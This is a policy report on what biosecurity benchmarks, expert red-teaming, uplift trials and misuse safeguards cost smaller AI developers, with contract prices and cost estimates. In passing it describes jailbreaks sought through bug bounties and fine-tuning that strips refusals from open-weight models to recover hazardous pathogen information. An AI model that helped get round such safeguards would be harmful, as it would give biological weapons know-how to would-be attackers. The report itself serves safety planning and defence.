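# What biosecurity testing and safeguards cost smaller AI developers

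## What does a developer pay for when it guards a model against biological misuse?

Biosecurity testing of an AI model checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Misuse safeguards block, detect or limit that help once people are using the model. The largest AI companies do both for their leading models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that every frontier laboratory's safety framework includes some reference to biological risk. Other developers are less consistent. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the documentation of eight developers and found no information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Their review dates from June 2025, and some of the four may have published something since.

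Cost is one possible reason. Few developers publish what they spend on this work, so the available figures are a mix of stated costs, contract prices, outside estimates and calculations based on these.

Developers spend money on these safeguards because they are concerned that a model can supply expertise that used to take years to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts across 30 countries, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic called the step precautionary because neither had definitive evidence that its model had crossed a danger threshold.

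How much AI models help with laboratory work is still unclear. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, described an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. The group with AI models did not do significantly better from start to finish than the group with only the internet. But those models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

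### From the end of training to release

Take an imaginary mid-size firm that has just finished training a language model and wants to sell access to it online. Its first bill is for benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model gets a score, and developers can reuse it on later models. Writing one takes specialists and a good deal of money, but for the best-known sets somebody else has already paid for that. The firm pays only to run them, which SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts at a fraction of the cost of development, though possibly still a significant sum if the model gets a lot of computing time to think about each answer. (SecureBio builds such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test.)

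The developer also pays for staff time. A raw test score usually understates what a determined user could get out of the model, because that user might add web search, write better prompts or train the model further on biological data. A firm that wants to know how much such a user could get needs its own staff to try these methods.

If the firm has properly tried to get a high score and the model still does badly, that is decent evidence that the model adds little danger, and the firm could reasonably stop there. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because benchmark questions leave out most of the practical difficulties of laboratory work. The expensive items therefore fall on developers whose models are good at biology, whatever those models cost to train.

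Developers also pay for expert red-teaming, in which specialists test what dangerous help the model gives. Large developers often bring in outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. A developer pays for the specialists' hours and for its own staff to set up access and act on the findings. It may also want a lawyer. An article in Lawfare warns that biological evaluations can risk violating US export-control law, even when American companies run them in good faith inside the country. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons add to the legal difficulty, and researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

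High scores and worrying red-team findings don't establish whether real people would get further with the model than without it. An uplift study tests this by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The task can be writing a plan or doing physical work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle actual biological material. SecureBio describes a "cost cliff" between benchmarks and a physical study with enough participants to give a clear answer.

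Time may be the worse obstacle. METR says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Its trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The imaginary firm would therefore rarely commission a wet-lab study for a single model. It would help fund a study that somebody runs once or twice a year, or go without one.

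If the firm still cannot rule out that its model would seriously help someone misuse biology, it needs safeguards before it sells anything. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, and it can build a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. METR guesses that recent classifiers for this purpose took teams of software engineers months to build.

Developers also need to test that their safeguards both block dangerous requests and allow legitimate ones, since a filter that blocks all of biology is easy to make but useless to a vaccine researcher. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a set of prompts for testing both. Some are prompts that a model should refuse no matter who asks. Another 149 cover research that a model should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public, and 144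 are harmless questions that a model should always answer. To serve verified researchers, a developer also needs a procedure for checking who they are.

### The year after release

Once customers arrive, the classifier uses computing time to screen each query. People have to review suspicious accounts and decide on applications for special access. The firm also loses business when it turns away legitimate scientists. Anthropic currently redirects most biology and chemistry requests from its leading model, Fable, to the older Opus 4.8, which it considers safer for those subjects. A small firm may not have a second model to send such requests to.

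All this assumes that the firm keeps the model on its own computers. If it instead publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, most of the running costs disappear because the firm can no longer see what users do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that such a release is irreversible, since users can disable the filters and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops refusing. METR suggests that a developer might release a model now and tighten its safeguards once results from a later trial are available, but an open-weight developer can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. It spends nearly all of its safeguard budget before release, and there is a fair argument that it should spend more for that reason.

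The firm will probably have a successor model within the year, and much of the testing will have to be repeated. Rerunning benchmarks is fairly cheap until they become too easy for the models, typically after a few generations. The firm also has to bring back red-teamers. The results of an uplift study go out of date quickly, and SecureBio expects that researchers might be able to repeat one annually but not for every release. It hopes that detailed records from each study will show which benchmark results correlate with real success in the laboratory, so that developers can rely on cheap tests between the expensive studies.

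| Item | When the firm pays | What drives the amount | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running benchmarks | Before each release | Computing time, staff time | Fixed, and due again for each model |
| Expert red-teaming | Before each release | Specialists' hours, legal advice | Fixed, and due again for each model |
| Uplift study | Once or twice a year at most | Participants, laboratory, organisers | Fixed, and one study can cover several models |
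| Building safeguards | Before the first release that needs them | Months of engineering | Fixed, with some upkeep |
| Running safeguards | Continuously after release | Queries, suspicious accounts, access requests | Running |

### Fixed costs, running costs and the burden ratio

Fixed costs do not grow with the number of users or queries, while running costs recur and grow with use. Retesting recurs but is not a running cost, because it depends on how many models a firm releases, not on how many customers each model has.

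The distinction matters because small firms cannot shrink a fixed cost by being small. A model with a thousand users needs the same benchmark questions and the same red-team hours as a model with a hundred million. The burden ratio gives a simple way to express this:

burden ratio = (fixed costs + running costs) / training budget

In a hypothetical example, firm A spends $200 million training a model and firm B spends $5 million. Each spends $600,000 on tests and on building safeguards. Running the safeguards in the first year costs A another $4 million and B, which has far fewer customers, $100,000. The total for testing and safeguards is 2.3% of A's training budget and 14% of B's. Running costs are 2% of the training budget for both firms, so the entire gap comes from the fixed $600,000, which is 0.3% of A's budget and 12% of B's.

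The ratio depends heavily on what counts as training spending. If B's $5 million covers only the final training run, and salaries and failed experiments bring its total research and development spending to $15 million, its ratio drops from 14% to just under 5%. A firm with a high ratio may still be able to pay if it has patient investors or revenue that far exceeds what it spent on training.

### Four kinds of smaller developer

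"Smaller developer" covers everyone below the few largest laboratories, and the organisations in that group face rather different bills.

The imaginary firm above is a mid-size company that trains large models from scratch. If its model is good at biology, the firm faces every cost in the table, but these costs are added to a training budget that is already substantial.

A firm that trains capable models cheaply may have a model that scores high enough to call for red-teaming and safeguards, but its budget is small, so this work takes up a larger share of it. These firms also matter a good deal for safety. A researcher who designed some of the first bioweapons evaluations at OpenAI asked in Lawfare what happens when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons", a reference to the Chinese developer of open-weight models, is widely available.

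Other firms skip most of the training and fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to a Cursor employee cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and Cursor did the rest, which is more than most fine-tuning involves. A firm like this inherits the base model's biological knowledge and any refusals the original developer trained in. But it can't rely on the original tests alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that fine-tuning has already stripped safeguards from open-weight models and recovered access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. A light fine-tuning job may cost so little that even modest retesting is expensive by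 comparison.

Academic groups building biological AI tools have different safeguards to choose from. Their models learn from biological data such as genetic sequences and produce designs for proteins or genomes. These models cannot detect a user's intent or refuse a request, so refusal training would not help. The group can leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data, restrict access to the model, or monitor its use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes a way of altering a genomic model's weights so that ordinary fine-tuning is less effective at restoring restricted knowledge of viruses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Most of these groups therefore spend close to nothing on safeguards now, and any requirement would be a new expense.

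### Do these costs protect large firms?

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues against Anthropic's proposals for regulating frontier models because he thinks safety requirements shield the companies that already meet them. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and government relations. If the law required all of these before release, he argues, the expense would become an advantage over challengers that did not yet have them. He concedes that the proposed thresholds spare small laboratories, but he worries that a well-funded newcomer's research spending could bring it under the rules before it has earned any revenue.

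Wilson (2024) takes the opposing view, that the sums are too small to matter. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of what Google's Gemini cost to train. She argues that training costs, rather than testing costs, keep competitors out, and that testing will cost even less relative to training as training budgets grow.

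Wilson's figure covers testing for all kinds of risk, including biology, but not building and running safeguards. Provos covers both testing and safeguards but doesn't put a price on them. Wilson's estimate is also old, and testing is getting more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators complained, mostly about cybersecurity tests, that bigger benchmarks are becoming too expensive to run because of the computing they use.

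Neither of them covers small firms in much detail. Wilson expresses $235,000 as a share of Google's and OpenAI's budgets, but the same sum would be 4.7% of the $5 million that the hypothetical firm B spent on training. For now, the law mostly leaves such firms alone, since neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law is aimed at small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Fewer firms could be exempt in future where the exemption depends on computing power. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that such a threshold spares smaller developers because heavy computing is expensive, but that falling prices will bring more of them within its scope.

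Public provision means that a government or a jointly funded body supplies tests, experts or safeguards free or below cost. It can change who enters the market only if these costs at least partly shield large firms from new competitors. If the costs are trivial for small developers as well as for Google, a free test makes little difference to a new firm's finances, and the case for providing one has to rest on safety.

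## What do benchmarks and expert red-teaming cost?

Writing a biology benchmark costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million, but a small developer almost never has to write one. Running an existing question-and-answer test probably costs it less than $20,000, mostly in staff time. Expert red-teaming costs more because specialists have to examine each new model from scratch. One exercise costs about $75,000 to $650,000, by a rough calculation. The range is wide mainly because developers rarely publish how many hours their red-teamers work.

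### Writing a benchmark

In February 2026, METR estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cost $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, a broader test of biology research skills, cost $2.9 million. METR was arguing that cost is less of a barrier to wet-lab trials than people assume, since the trial of 153 novices with the research organisation Active Site cost $1.9 million, comparable to what people already spend on benchmarks.

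METR doesn't explain how it reached either number, but its figure for LAB-Bench is probably a rounded grant. Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse benchmarks for biology research and development* records a grant of $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, the nonprofit that wrote LAB-Bench. If so, the $2.9 million is better read as the cost of a two-year programme of benchmark writing than as the cost of LAB-Bench itself. The grant was for "benchmarks" in the plural, and Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates it to March 2024. FutureHouse released LAB-Bench that July, four months into the grant, so some of the money must have gone to later work, and some of the work on LAB-Bench may have been done before the grant.

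The VCT figure is harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Latest from the FMF* that the AI Safety Fund, which it works with, supported both the VCT and a benchmark on bacterial threats. It doesn't give the amount, so the $0.4 million remains METR's estimate.

Most of the money presumably goes to specialists. SecureBio, which developed the VCT, required question writers on one of its projects to have at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research experience. It paid them by the question and offered $200 for each person they referred who got five questions into the final set. A benchmark also needs a human score to compare the model with. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well experts do on the VCT when they work in groups. That is about 9% of METR's estimate for the whole test.

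Dividing each total by the number of questions gives a rough cost per question. The VCT has 322 questions, so each cost about $1,240. FutureHouse's release has 2,457 questions (Rodriques 2024, *LAB-Bench*), or about $1,200 each if the whole grant went on them. These figures are close partly by luck, since the VCT total is an estimate and the grant covered more than one benchmark. Still, a developer that wanted 100 private questions could use $120,000 as a starting guess.

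Biology doesn't look unusually expensive by this measure. The FutureHouse grant came from a general call for proposals on testing AI agents, and other grants from that call were similar in size. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge in America data science benchmark* lists $517,693 over two years, and its *Center for Open Science LLM research benchmark* lists $1.7 million, also over two years, for a test of whether models can evaluate and replicate research.

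### Running a benchmark on one model

Developers can download LAB-Bench. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* provides free code that runs the questions on a chosen model with a few commands.

Developers rarely publish what it costs them to run a benchmark. The nearest public figure is an $18,550 grant from Open Philanthropy to SecureBio for an online dashboard that tracks how leading models do on biology tests. The grant covers building the dashboard, so it is at best weak evidence that tracking several models on several tests costs less than $100,000.

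A rough estimate based on assumed inputs can fill some of the gap. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Suppose a model uses 5,000 tokens per LAB-Bench question, including its reasoning, and a million tokens cost $10. One pass through the 2,457 questions then takes about 12 million tokens and costs $123. Ten passes with different prompts cost around $1,200. If two engineers each spend two weeks on this at $100 an hour, their time adds $16,000. Even if tokens cost five times as much, staff time would still be the larger expense.

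Computing costs more for agentic benchmarks, in which the model works through a task in many steps, searching databases or running software, and may reread its earlier work at every step. If such a benchmark has 200 tasks and each uses two million tokens, one pass costs $4,000 at the same price and ten passes cost $40,000, so computing costs more than the engineers. A developer testing its own model on its own machines would pay less than these retail prices, but it could otherwise use those machines to serve customers or train its next model.

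Some benchmarks also need people to grade the answers. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried out the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), which has 1,010 prompts that call for long written answers. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions, but the team thought a simple automated check could not judge whether a long answer would help an attacker, so it recruited 15 experts. Some had doctorate-level training in microbiology, and others knew about biodefence or how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them.

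Ackerman and colleagues don't report how long the grading took or what they paid for it. At five minutes per answer, which is a guess, the 15 experts would need 250 to 500 hours in total. At $100 to $250 an hour, also a guess, the grading would cost $25,000 to $125,000, far more than the computing. A developer could save money by using fewer graders per answer. The pilot had only 942 answers to grade after excluding refusals and nonsense, so each got about three to six ratings. Two ratings per answer would take 157 hours and cost $16,000 to $39,000. But the team used the extra ratings to discard scores far from the median, and a developer with only two ratings per answer couldn't tell which one was the outlier.

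Three of the experts also had a small practical problem with a new rating tool, which skipped some of the prompts, and all three went back to the older one. A large laboratory that runs these tests several times a year can fix its tools and reuse them, but a small firm running them for the first time bears the expense of such mistakes for just one model.

### What governments have paid

Governments publish many of their contracts, and these are the best available evidence of market prices. The UK has disclosed the most purchases. Its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and had a contract with Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, from 15 January to 8 April 2024. The contract was worth £392,486.78, or $501,784.52 (DSIT, 2024).

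The contract ran for eight weeks and cost $334,523, and DSIT then extended it by four weeks for another $167,262. Both parts come to $41,815 a week, so the institute seems to have been paying for a team's time rather than a finished product. At $100 to $250 an hour, that would cover four to ten full-time specialists. DSIT describes the work only as analysis and research for the institute's safety programmes, so an outsider can't tell how much of it was red-teaming.

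In the same months, DSIT (2024) paid FutureHouse £235,084 for eight weeks' work on "tool-enabled bio evals", an early kind of agentic test in which the model can use software tools. This contract makes the LAB-Bench figure harder to interpret, because FutureHouse was working on biology tests for two funders at once and may have used some of the same material for both.

Deloitte won the next two contracts. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists one at £400,000 for automated benchmarks covering the full range of relevant chemical and biological abilities. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) lists the other at £950,000 for wider work: the supplier writes questions and grading rules, provides expert scores for comparison, and grades answers. The larger contract also supports the institute's uplift studies, and Deloitte expected to pass about 9% of it to a subcontractor for wet-lab work. The institute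 bought one small laboratory uplift study separately for £210,280.96, according to DSIT. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), the original call for bids, set a term of 12 months with a possible six more.

The £950,000 was probably DSIT's budget rather than a price set by competition. DSIT announced that figure as its estimate in August 2024, received three bids, and signed for exactly that amount the following February. When the institute bought cybersecurity and autonomy testing a few months later, 18 suppliers bid for the £5 million contract, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The two competitions ran under different procedures, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with few firms being able to test for biological risk.

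*Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (NIST, 2025) announces that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, has agreements with five suppliers: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements have a ceiling of $3 million and cover a first year that began in August 2025, plus four optional years. CAISI spends money only when it places an order (Signature Science, 2025). Spending the full $3 million over five years would average $600,000 a year, but CAISI could spend far less.

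The European figure is the least certain. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office sought contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. It split the work into six lots, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by someone who works in EU procurement support, puts that lot at €1.8 million. The post's values for the six lots add up to €9.08 million, the same total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave before the tender opened. This is decent evidence that €1.8 million was the original plan. But *Artificial Intelligence Act* (licitatia.ro, 2025), a Romanian listing of public tenders, shows a total estimate of €9.33 million in July 2025. If the extra €250,000 all went to the CBRN lot and the other lots stayed the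 same, the CBRN lot would be worth €2.05 million. No official source confirms either value for the lot.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice, the European Commission asks for risk-modelling workshops, new tests that stay private to the Commission, a standard reporting template and regular briefings, with red-teaming and uplift studies available on demand. FAR.AI Staff (2026) report in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that their organisation, an AI safety nonprofit, will lead this work for three years, but they do not state its price. Its partner SecureBio will supply existing tests such as the VCT, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform (SecureBio, 2026).

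Dividing each price by the length of the contract makes them easier to compare:

| Buyer and supplier | Value | Period | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, Gryphon Scientific | £392,487 | 12 weeks | £32,700 |
| DSIT, FutureHouse | £235,084 | 8 weeks | £29,400 |
| DSIT, Deloitte | £400,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
| DSIT, Deloitte | £950,000 | 12 months | £18,200 |
| NIST, five suppliers | Up to $3 million | Up to 5 years | Up to $11,500 |
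| European Commission, group led by FAR.AI | About €1.8 million (unconfirmed) | 3 years | €11,500 |

The two British contracts from early 2024 cost the most per week. DSIT awarded both without a competition, when the institute was new and wanted results within weeks. A developer with a finished model and a release date is under similar time pressure, so these two contracts may be the best guide to what it would pay for urgent work.

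### Why a developer's price may differ

Governments mostly pay for things they can reuse. The £950,000 bought questions, grading rules and expert scores that the institute can apply to every model it tests. A developer with one model needs only one set of results, so the £950,000 isn't what testing that model would cost. The European price also includes workshops and briefings for officials, which a developer wouldn't need.

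Other differences raise the developer's price. It needs somebody to fix the problems that the testers find, while a government can just report them. It may have to pay extra for fast work. It is also a less attractive customer than a ministry, because it buys a small amount once and can't offer a three-year contract. This matters because there are few suppliers. SecureBio and Deloitte each appear in two of the three jurisdictions. Frontier Design Group, which has an American agreement, and Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor on the European one, are the two firms behind B3. A supplier with several government customers can turn down a small firm or quote it a high price.

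### An estimate for expert red-teaming

Red-teaming has no standard scope. Signature Science, which has sold the service since 2023, says its threat experts work with the developer and act out scenarios as malicious users. They look for dangerous information that the model gives either freely or only when manipulated. They also check whether the science is right, since a confident wrong answer may be harmless. A version of this work could take one supplier a week and another three months.

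The cost is:

experts × hours per expert × hourly rate + management and security

Neither the hours nor the rates for expert red-teaming are public, but two of the sources above suggest a range. Ackerman and colleagues, who built B3 and have a reason to present it as the cheaper option, write that it takes far fewer resources than red-teaming. Their claim is plausible, because an open-ended search for dangerous answers probably takes at least as much expert time as rating a fixed list. B3 took perhaps 250 to 500 hours on the guess above, so 500 hours is a sensible minimum for red-teaming. The $501,785 Gryphon contract gives a plausible upper figure of about 2,000 hours at $250 an hour.

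| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10 | 20 |
| Hours each | 50 | 100 |
| Hourly rate (assumed) | $100 | $250 |
| Experts' fees | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Management and security (assumed) | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $650,000 |

The $100 rate is meant to represent early-career scientists hired directly by the developer, and the $250 rate senior specialists hired through a consultancy. Management and security covers the person who runs the exercise, a lawyer's time, controlled access to the model, and safe storage for transcripts that may contain dangerous material. The share is larger in the low case because some of this work is the same however many experts take part.

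Hours affect the total fees more than rates do. The low case at the high rate would cost $125,000 in fees, and the high case at the low rate would cost $200,000. A developer that wants to save money should therefore consider what it asks the experts to do before negotiating their pay. For instance, it might run benchmarks first and have the experts test only the areas where the model did well.

Wilson's total of $235,000 covers pre-release tests for every kind of risk, yet it falls well inside this range for biology alone. Her total is plausible if red-teaming costs are at the low end, but at the high end a developer would spend nearly three times as much on red-teaming alone.

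A firm could spend less on testing by using its own staff. But many small developers don't employ anyone with the right background, and the engineers who built the model are likely to miss things that a virologist would notice immediately. Academic groups that build biological AI tools already have experts on staff, so for them testing mainly takes time away from research.

### Paying only for successful attacks

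A bug bounty offers outsiders a prize for breaking a system. In bounties for biological misuse, they usually look for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model to answer questions it should refuse. Bounties appeal to small firms because the firms pay nothing for failed attempts. Three winners at a hypothetical $25,000 each would cost a firm $75,000 in prizes, the same as the low case for red-teaming.

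But a bounty and a red team test different things. A bounty tests whether people can get past the safeguards, so it is of little use to a developer that has not built any. It also provides little evidence of how dangerous the answers would be. The firm still needs biologists to judge the entries. It also needs to vet entrants, because a winning entry is a working method for extracting dangerous information. A well-known company can expect skilled people to enter partly for the reputation, but an obscure one may have to offer more money or accept few skilled entrants.

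Cybersecurity prices give some idea of what skilled attackers can earn elsewhere. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that information about one unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that governments bid the price up. A jailbreak is a different product and may sell for far less. Still, people with rare skills have other offers, so a small firm's token prize may attract nobody who could win it.

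### Why the bill comes back

A benchmark saturates when models score so well on it that it no longer separates safe models from worrying ones. The VCT saturated almost immediately. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the test, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Developers had relied on such tests to show that a model knew less than an expert, but they can't make that case for a model that outscores experts.

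METR notes that models beat most of these benchmarks within months and argues that the cost of creating one should be spread over its short life. A $400,000 benchmark costs $200,000 a year if it stays useful for two years, but $800,000 a year if it lasts six months, because two are needed each year. On that view, a benchmark is not obviously cheaper than an experiment with human participants.

A saturated benchmark, one that the best models have already beaten, can still help a small developer rule out danger from a weaker model. If a small firm's model scores 10% on the VCT after a serious attempt to raise the score, the firm has the same reassurance that a leading laboratory would have had from that score a few years ago, at almost no cost. Once the firm's model catches up with the best ones, the firm loses this cheap way of ruling out danger and has to consider red-teaming. Its bill for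 biological testing can therefore rise from under $20,000 to six figures between one model and the next.

Benchmarks also become less useful when their questions leak into training data. Anyone can download LAB-Bench, so a model may have been trained on its questions. B3 partly avoids this problem because it has no published answers to learn from, but for the same reason it needs expensive human graders. The European Commission is paying for tests that it will keep private. These should stay useful for longer, but developers can't simply download and run them.

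The computing bill may grow as well. The testers who complained to Axios about it mostly work on security, so their experience is only indirect evidence about biology. But the same increase should occur there, because a biology task that takes hundreds of steps, like a hacking task, uses more tokens than a multiple-choice question. In the example above, moving from 5,000 tokens per question to two million per task multiplied the computing for each item by 400, so token prices would have to fall 400-fold to cancel the increase. The testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model and quickly hit its usage limits. A developer testing its own model avoids that problem, but a firm that fine-tunes a model on someone else's servers might not.

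A firm has some choice in how often it pays for red-teaming. Fully red-teaming three releases a year would cost $225,000 in the low case and $1.95 million in the high case. Most firms would presumably red-team the first model in a family, rerun only the benchmarks for small updates, and bring the experts back if the scores jump. That is reasonable until the models score near the maximum on the benchmarks. After that, the scores can't show whether an update has made the model more dangerous, so the firm has to pay the experts again or release the update without knowing.

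## What does an uplift study cost?

Once a model scores near the maximum on biology benchmarks, the most direct way to learn whether it helps people is to watch people use it. The largest public laboratory trial of this kind cost $1.9 million, and its results were compatible with anything from slightly hindering participants to doubling their success. Studies done on computers, or with only a few people in a laboratory, probably cost $150,000 to $300,000 but address narrower questions. A small developer could pay a similar amount for a share in a large trial if it can accept getting the results after release.

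### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study that Active Site began in June 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had hardly any laboratory experience. Seventy-six randomly chosen participants could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions at biosafety level 2, the level for moderately hazardous organisms.

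The organisers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included useless ones and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks mimicked the route from a genetic sequence to a working virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also practised handling tiny volumes of liquid and measured the amount of RNA in a sample.

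Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three core tasks. Active Site points out that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of people kept cells alive, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group also reached nearly every intermediate step the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

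Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range makes a very large effect unlikely but leaves most other possibilities open. They chose this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

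### Where the money went

The $1.9 million comes from METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial. That is about $12,400 per participant. Each person had 156 scheduled hours in the laboratory, or 23,868 for the whole group, so each hour cost about $80. Only 128 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and the total comes to about $14,800 for each of them.

Assumed rates give a rough breakdown of the cost. Participants received an hourly wage and attended 37 sessions on average. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $453,000. Four staff at $150,000 a year for 15 months would cost $750,000. That leaves about $700,000 for the laboratory, equipment, materials and other expenses. If this is roughly right, staff were the largest expense, and four people could probably have run a somewhat bigger trial.

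Some of the work serves only to make the result believable. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the organisers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them so that the scientists judging them couldn't tell which group each came from. An independent statistician assigned people to groups. A small firm could save money by skipping these steps, but outsiders would then have little reason to believe a finding that its own model is safe.

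The next trial should be cheaper to set up, because Active Site has already designed the tasks and Hong and colleagues have published their analysis code. METR also expects an experienced team could work faster. But the $1.9 million may not include all the help the organisers received. Hong and colleagues thank employees of six large AI developers, among others, for help with design and operations. A little-known firm running its own trial might have to pay for similar help.

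### What certainty costs

The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than the organisers expected. Their pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to detect such a difference:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The value of a depends on the risk the organisers accept of reporting a benefit that doesn't exist. If they accept a 5% risk and test only whether AI helps, not whether it hinders, a is 1.645. The value of b depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and is 1.282 for 90% power. With the expected success rates, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 that Active Site planned.

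The actual success rate without AI was 6.6%. Suppose that AI doubled it to 13.2% and that the organisers wanted 80% power, for which b is 0.842:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250

A trial of 500 people would cost about $4.1 million if half of the original $1.9 million was fixed. It would cost $6.2 million if every expense grew in proportion to the number of participants, but that is too high because the tasks only need to be designed once. METR says that most costs are fixed, though it is referring to adding models to a trial, not people.

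The table applies the same formula to other goals. All the costs are calculations from the $1.9 million, and every row assumes 80% power.

| Success rate to detect, against 6.6% without AI | People per group | Cost if everything scales | Cost if half was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% (a tripling) | 78 | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| 13.2% (a doubling) | 250 | $6.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 13.2%, with a 0.5% risk of a false positive | 473 | $11.7 million | $6.8 million |
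| 11% | 510 | $12.7 million | $7.3 million |

Active Site's trial was therefore about the right size to detect a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter 0.5% standard for new claims about cause and effect. The 11% is a forecast from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, in which Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biologists what share of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in later years. The median answer was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. If these forecasts are right, a repeat of the same size would probably find no statistically significant effect for years, even if AI was helping a little.

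These forecasters have been wrong before, though. Before they knew the 2025 results, their median guesses were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists among them were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. So a firm planning a trial can't rely on experts to estimate how many participants it needs. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials, either of which would raise the cost.

Choosing easier tasks would save far more. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 40% to 80% takes only about 16 people per group. But a task that 40% of novices can do without help is probably a poor stand-in for making a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. This works well if AI makes a dramatic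 difference, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take more than 1,800 people per group. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hard task and score people on how many steps they complete.

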